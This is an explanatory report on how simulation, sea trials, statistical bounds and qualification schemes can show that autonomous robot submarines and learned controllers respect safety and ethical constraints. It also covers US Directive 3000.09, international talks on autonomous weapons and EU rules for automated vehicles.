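Brutzman and colleagues warned in 2022 that it is even harder to prove that software behaves correctly when it has learned its policy. In Hickok's simulated tests, InternW0-Δ, one of the two best learned controllers, placed one object next to another in 72% of attempts with objects from its training, but in only 18% with unfamiliar kinds of object. The instruction had the same form each time, so a tester who used only familiar objects would have approved a behaviour that usually fails on new ones. Another controller, LaWAM, scored 39% overall but 18% on tests with new backgrounds and robot colours.

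The language model handled unfamiliar objects much better. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to move the arm while Galaxea 0.5 controlled the grasping, and this system succeeded on 85% of simulated tasks with familiar objects and 80% with unfamiliar kinds. The result depended heavily on the software around the model. On a set of 60 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 35% when it commanded the arm directly and on 85% with the code and the grasping controller. A different language model, MiMo v2.6 Pro, succeeded on 55% with the same tools. Vetting therefore applies to one model with one set of tools, and a planner who updates either should repeat the tests.

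Learned controllers can also have dangerous behaviours that testers must search for. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a 2025 study in which the Gemini Robotics team searched for unsafe behaviour using a video model that predicts what a robot's cameras would see. The team then reproduced this behaviour on the real robot. Simulation therefore worked for finding faults, but the video model underestimated how often the controllers would succeed.

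Mathematical proof is another way to check a learned controller. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes tools that check whether a trained network meets a specification, and researchers have applied such verification to the sonar networks of the underwater vehicle in its case studies. The specification is often hard to write. A person understands "avoid collisions with pedestrians", but a proof about a network requires a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of the network's inputs.

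Small error rates also add up over a mission. If a mission runs through five goals and each behaviour independently reports the right outcome 98% of the time, all five reports are right on only 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of missions. The mission graph still limits the damage, since a learned search cannot start an attack that the graph does not contain. But the learned controller steers during the search, so it can still take the submarine too close to a ship.

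### Ways to narrow the gap

Better simulators are the most obvious remedy, and simulators are improving. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used detailed reconstructions of real scenes, including soft objects, and found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates. Detailed simulation is slow, so *SimFusion* (2026) combines a faster simulator with a detailed one and uses the detailed one wherever the two are likely to disagree. The most serious disagreement is a failure that the faster simulator misses, because testers who relied on it would not learn of the danger.

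Testers can also run the same test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a real defect if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a cautious planner should investigate a failure in any one of them. Agreement also proves little if the simulators share a mistake. For example, if every simulator wrongly gives the sonar a range of 5,000 metres, they will all show the submarine escaping.

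In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the vehicle's real computer, and sometimes other parts, to a simulated world. This could reveal that the computer takes ten seconds to process a sonar scan. Tests with physical parts do reveal problems that software simulation misses, as in the space-debris project in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, where some requirements looked satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the real arm. But if the simulator generates the sonar's echoes, the test will not reveal that the real sonar detects ships only at 2,000 metres.

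Widening the safety margin is an easier way to allow for simulation error. In the test where the self-driving car came 3.91 metres closer than predicted, an extra four metres in the simulated requirement would have covered the error. But a margin helps only if the vehicle can act on it. If the sonar detects ships at 2,000 metres, raising the standoff in the orders from 1,000 metres to 1,500 changes nothing, because the submarine already moves away as soon as it detects the ship. The planner has to add the margin elsewhere, for example in the choice of waters. With that sonar range, a submarine with a top speed of 4 metres per second can keep 1,000 metres away from ships that travel at up to 2,000 × 4/1,000 = 8 metres per second, or about 16 knots. A planner who assumed sonar this poor from the start could restrict the mission to waters where ships are no faster than that.

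Run-time monitors can check the assumptions behind a simulation as well as the constraints. The submarine could estimate its sonar range from the noise and temperature of the water, and end the search with a constraint outcome if the estimate fell below the 5,000 metres assumed in the tests. A monitor works only if it does not depend on the part that has failed. The design for a nuclear inspection robot in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* therefore keeps the safety system physically separate from the controls.

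Statistical methods can also combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses paired trials, which run the same situation in simulation and on the real robot. The average difference between the paired results is an estimate of the simulator's bias. In Hickok's tests, for example, GR00T's success rate was 31 percentage points lower on the real arm. If thousands of further simulated trials gave a success rate of 55%, the corrected estimate would be 24%. According to *Physical AI*, this approach needs 20 to 25% fewer real trials for similar precision, but engineers must measure the bias again whenever the controller or the conditions change.

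*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a way to use simulated tests to estimate a real failure rate without having to trust the simulator. For each possible failure rate, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that rate before every real trial. If the rate is correct, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the program rules out any rate for which it does. Simulated results determine only how much to bet. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide range of remaining rates, but that range still has at least a 95% chance of including the true rate. In the paper's experiments, the range was about 52% narrower than with other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

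When breaches are rare, however, the method still needs many real trials. Even the best possible bet against a breach rate of p multiplies the money by only 1/(1 − p) after a trial without a breach. Reaching 20 units after n clean trials therefore requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is the 3/n bound again. Fifty clean missions at sea cannot rule out a breach rate of 5%, however good the simulator is. To get down to 0.1%, the navy would need about 3,000 clean missions, or a reason to trust the simulator that is independent of those trials.

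## Sea trials, qualification and legal requirements

The naval group has tested two robot submarines in Monterey Bay, California, and both did their jobs. Neither had ethical constraints in its orders, so the trials support the group's method of controlling a robot but not its method of keeping the robot within ethical limits. The group has since proposed to qualify robots much as navies qualify sailors. The proposal is still an outline, and it leaves out most of what a tester would need to decide whether a robot has passed.

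### Phoenix and Aries in Monterey Bay

The group started building its first submarine, Phoenix, in 1990 and took it to sea in the mid-1990s. In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues describe it as 6 feet long and about 600 pounds. The group tested Phoenix first in a swimming pool and then in a deeper tank, where an operator watched it and stayed connected by a floating cable. Its onboard computer could steer but could not run the Prolog program that directed the mission, so the group added a second computer and tested the pair in the tank. Before the ocean trials, the group installed a navigation system that used satellite fixes and water speed to correct its own drift.

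Phoenix followed a fixed script with no branches for failed tasks. Its successor, Aries, was about 8 feet long, weighed about 1,000 pounds, and had larger batteries for longer surveys. Aries ran missions written in AVCL, and some of its trials in Monterey Bay used separate branches for success and failure. Brutzman and colleagues report that Aries finished all its planned tasks before they retired it.

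| Part of the group's later scheme | Phoenix at sea | Aries at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of control | Yes | Yes |
| Orders in AVCL | No | Yes |
| Branches for success and failure | No | Yes |
| Constraint outcome | No | No |
| Ethical constraints checked during the mission | No | No |
| Orders checked with the Mission Execution Ontology | No | No |

The trials in the first three rows showed that real motors, batteries, navigation and mission software work together in salt water, which a simulator cannot show. They also make it plausible that a submarine could follow a third branch, since the strategic level handles a constraint reply in the same way as the other two replies.

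The difficult part is producing that reply in time. Aries had to recognise whether a task had succeeded or failed, but neither submarine had to predict a breach. During the Phoenix trials, safety depended on human supervisors, who could keep the submarine out of trouble even if its orders contained no constraints.

Sea trials can also overstate a robot's reliability because the surviving records are incomplete. The group notes that robots lost at sea often take their logs with them. If a submarine fails to detect a ship, collides with it and sinks, investigators may have no record of the mistake, whereas they have a full log of every uneventful mission. A fair count must therefore treat a lost vehicle as a failure unless other evidence explains the loss.

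### No published sea trial of the constraints

Brutzman and colleagues recommended field experiments in 2020, and their 2021 project sheet still describes the work as "building to perform field experimentation". There appears to be no published report that describes a later trial of a robot running a mission with ethical constraints at sea and gives the outcome of those constraints. The US Navy may have run such trials without publishing the results.

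An undated sheet by Brutzman and colleagues describes the test missions as "entering TRL 5". The technology readiness level (TRL) scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in real missions. At level 5, engineers test the main components together in reasonably realistic conditions, which can be simulated. Level 7 requires a working prototype in the kind of environment where people will use it. Even level 5 seems high for the four naval missions, because the group did not publish a complete simulated run of each one with its constraints.

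The lack of a trial also weakens one of the group's larger claims. In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues suggest that requiring this type of mission software might have prevented deaths in recent aircraft and self-driving car accidents. To do so, the software would have had to recognise the danger in time, and nobody has tested whether it can.

A first trial could be low-risk and inexpensive. A submarine 30 metres down is in little danger from a small boat on the surface, so testers could drive a boat straight at its position and measure the distance between them with an independent tracking system. The submarine would pass a run if it reported a constraint outcome early enough, moved away and went on to the correct goal. Testers could also disconnect the emergency beacon partway through a search and see where the submarine went next. A few dozen runs would not prove that breaches are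 rare, but they would quickly show if the sonar detected boats at 2,000 metres instead of 5,000.

### Qualifying a robot as a navy qualifies a sailor

Before sailors stand watch alone, they work through a qualification card, a list of skills and knowledge, and a qualified person signs off each item. Brutzman and colleagues want a similar card for robots. The key question in their 2020 report is whether *qualified* robots can correctly follow human orders. They answer yes, which makes the requirements for qualifying important.

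They propose four levels, each with one of the naval test missions as its example:

| Level | What the robot may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Save lives in close coordination with a commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Save lives far from the commander | Lifeboat |
| 3. Advanced | Save lives or use lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Pirates |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same where opponents jam signals or set traps, with human confirmation of targets and authorization to fire | Hospital ship |

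The order is sensible because a robot has to work beside its ship before anyone trusts it over the horizon. But the levels combine difficulties that do not always occur together. A rescue robot might meet radio jamming, which belongs to Level 4, even though it carries no weapon. It is more worrying that a Level 3 robot may use lethal force before it is tested against deception at Level 4, since real pirates could easily pose as fishermen. A cautious navy would require the deception tests before it armed any robot.

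The proposed process for moving up the levels has these steps:

1. Planners check the mission orders with the ontology.
2. Testers run carefully designed scenarios in a simulator, with the robot's real hardware and software connected to it.
3. Some of the scenarios try to provoke the robot into breaking its constraints.
4. The testers record every decision the robot makes, and keep the results as a certificate for that version of its hardware and software.
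5. People review the logs and outcomes and look for lessons.

Tying the certificate to one version is a good rule, because a software update can change how a robot behaves. However, Brutzman and colleagues do not include a sea trial in their list of requirements, though elsewhere in the report they recommend field experiments as a way to advance the research. A navy that followed the list literally could qualify a submarine that had never been tested at sea. A better sequence would put sea trials between the simulated tests and the final human approval.

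The comparison with sailors also has limits. A sailor's card can be short because it can leave out what everyone who takes the test already knows, such as not to run over a swimmer. A robot has only the knowledge its makers built into it, so its card would have to cover many things that no examiner would think to ask a person. But a tester can give a robot the same test a thousand times, and can learn a lot from one robot's results about others with identical hardware and software.

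In this scheme, someone first certifies that the robot can do a type of job, and a commander then approves each mission. Brutzman and colleagues suggest that a commander should be able to say that they understand the mission and that their own team could carry it out. This is a good test of whether the orders are clear, but the crew might succeed by using common sense that the robot lacks. To judge whether the robot can follow the orders, the commander has to rely on the certificate, which is of little help unless it specifies what the robot passed.

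### Signed orders and a record of every message

Brutzman and colleagues also want qualification to cover the security of orders. Each mission file would carry a digital signature, a code that lets the robot confirm who sent the file and that nobody has changed it. Ships and robots would keep a shared record of all their messages, so that they could detect a missing one.

In their example, an opponent captures a friendly robot, uses it to attack a neutral ship, and then claims that the robot or its commander went rogue. Investigators could check the record, find no signed order for the attack, and show that the commander was not to blame. This would help with the problem of responsibility, as long as the record is complete.

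A signature does not show that the orders are right. The hospital-ship file that skipped the approval step would have been just as dangerous with a valid signature. The commander should also review and sign the converted file, because the conversion program may have filled in missing failure branches.

### Missing pass criteria

The 2020 report leaves the tests' expected results to future work. It does not specify how many runs a robot must complete, how many breaches would disqualify it, or how accurately it must identify ships. Without such figures, two examiners could watch the same trials and reach opposite decisions.

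The following entries show what a card for the search-and-sample submarine might contain. The numbers are only illustrations.

| What the card should settle | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Acceptable breach rate | No more than 1% of missions, with 95% confidence |
| Timely warnings | A constraint outcome in time to keep 1,000 m away, in at least 99% of staged approaches |
| False alarms | No more than 5% of searches abandoned without good reason |
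| Sensor range | Boats detected at 5,000 m in the waters where the submarine will work |
| Lost vehicles | A failure, unless other evidence explains the loss |
| Requalification | After any change to the sonar, the software or the type of waters |

The stricter the numbers a navy chooses, the more sea trials it needs. By the 3/n rule, the first entry alone would take about 300 missions at sea without a breach, which is most of a year for one submarine completing a mission a day. A navy could run several identical submarines at once or accept a weaker guarantee. It could also use simulated results to reduce the number of sea trials, but only after checking how closely the simulator matches conditions at sea.

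False alarms also need a limit, because otherwise a submarine could pass every safety test by reporting a constraint outcome as soon as it left the dock. An armed robot would need further entries, such as how often it may misidentify a ship and how long it must wait for a commander's answer.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It replaced the 2012 version, which the naval group used as its guide. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the latest in March 2026. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the provisions described here may have changed.

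The directive's best-known rule requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander might exercise this judgement by choosing the target area, time limit and type of target before launch, since the rule does not require a person to approve every shot. The naval group's mission graphs suit this rule because they show a commander where the robot may attack and where it must ask for approval. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so the directive alone does not determine whether an approval given three hours ago is still sufficient.

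Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the people who authorize, direct or operate such a weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A robot's qualification therefore does not excuse a commander who sends it on an unlawful mission.

The directive requires checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic trials during development and under operational conditions. These tests must show that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 version adds limits on area. If it cannot meet these limits, it must stop or ask a person before continuing. This requirement is close to a constraint outcome in the naval scheme, with "stop" and "ask the commander" as the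 next goals.

A simulated test can count as part of this evidence, but it cannot replace trials under operational conditions. For major weapons programmes, federal law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users, and excludes assessments that rely only on computer modelling or simulation. The naval group's published results would fall well short of that standard. Its hospital-ship scenario, for example, has a scripted opponent instead of one who adapts.

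The directive covers weapons, so it would apply to the armed robots at Levels 3 and 4 but not to the unarmed search-and-sample submarine. It therefore does not cover collisions caused by unarmed vehicles, which the naval group also wants to prevent.

CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Its scope could also grow if the Pentagon adopted that view, because testers would have to examine the software that labels a ship as hostile, even when a person fires the weapon. This would help, since the naval scheme takes much of that software for granted.

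### International rules after the Geneva decision

No treaty sets a test that an autonomous weapon must pass. Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

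The Congressional Research Service notes that international bodies have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so any future treaty would also have to specify which weapons it covers.

The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review each new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. The protocol does not specify how to test a weapon, so a country may use simulations in its review. No international body decides whether those simulations are good enough.

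A reviewer would still need evidence about the weapon's likely behavior. If a drone's makers claim that it can distinguish a hospital ship from a warship, a simulation that assumes perfect identification cannot support the claim. The reviewer would need results from tests of real sensors on real ships, in poor weather and with false signals.

In 2019, the convention's members endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another is that risks should be assessed throughout design, testing and deployment. The naval group could accept both without changing its approach, but an examiner could not use either to decide whether to pass a robot that made one mistake in 200 trials.

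### A civil comparison with driverless cars

Civil rules are more specific in places. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles allows manufacturers to use simulated tests as evidence if they first show that the simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. The regulation also requires tests on a track and on real roads, an audit of how the company manages safety, and reports on how the vehicles perform after they go on sale.

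Manufacturers have to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 cars driving nonstop for nearly three and a half years. No manufacturer could do that before selling its first car, which is why the audits and later reports matter so much.

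Robot submarines are few and their missions vary, so a navy has less data to work with than there is for cars, which share roads and accident statistics. It could still borrow the idea of collecting evidence after approval. A submarine might first qualify only for open water with little traffic, with people reviewing the log of every mission. If the submarine kept its distance from the few ships it met, the navy could allow it closer to shipping lanes, then withdraw that permission after a breach or a change to the sonar.
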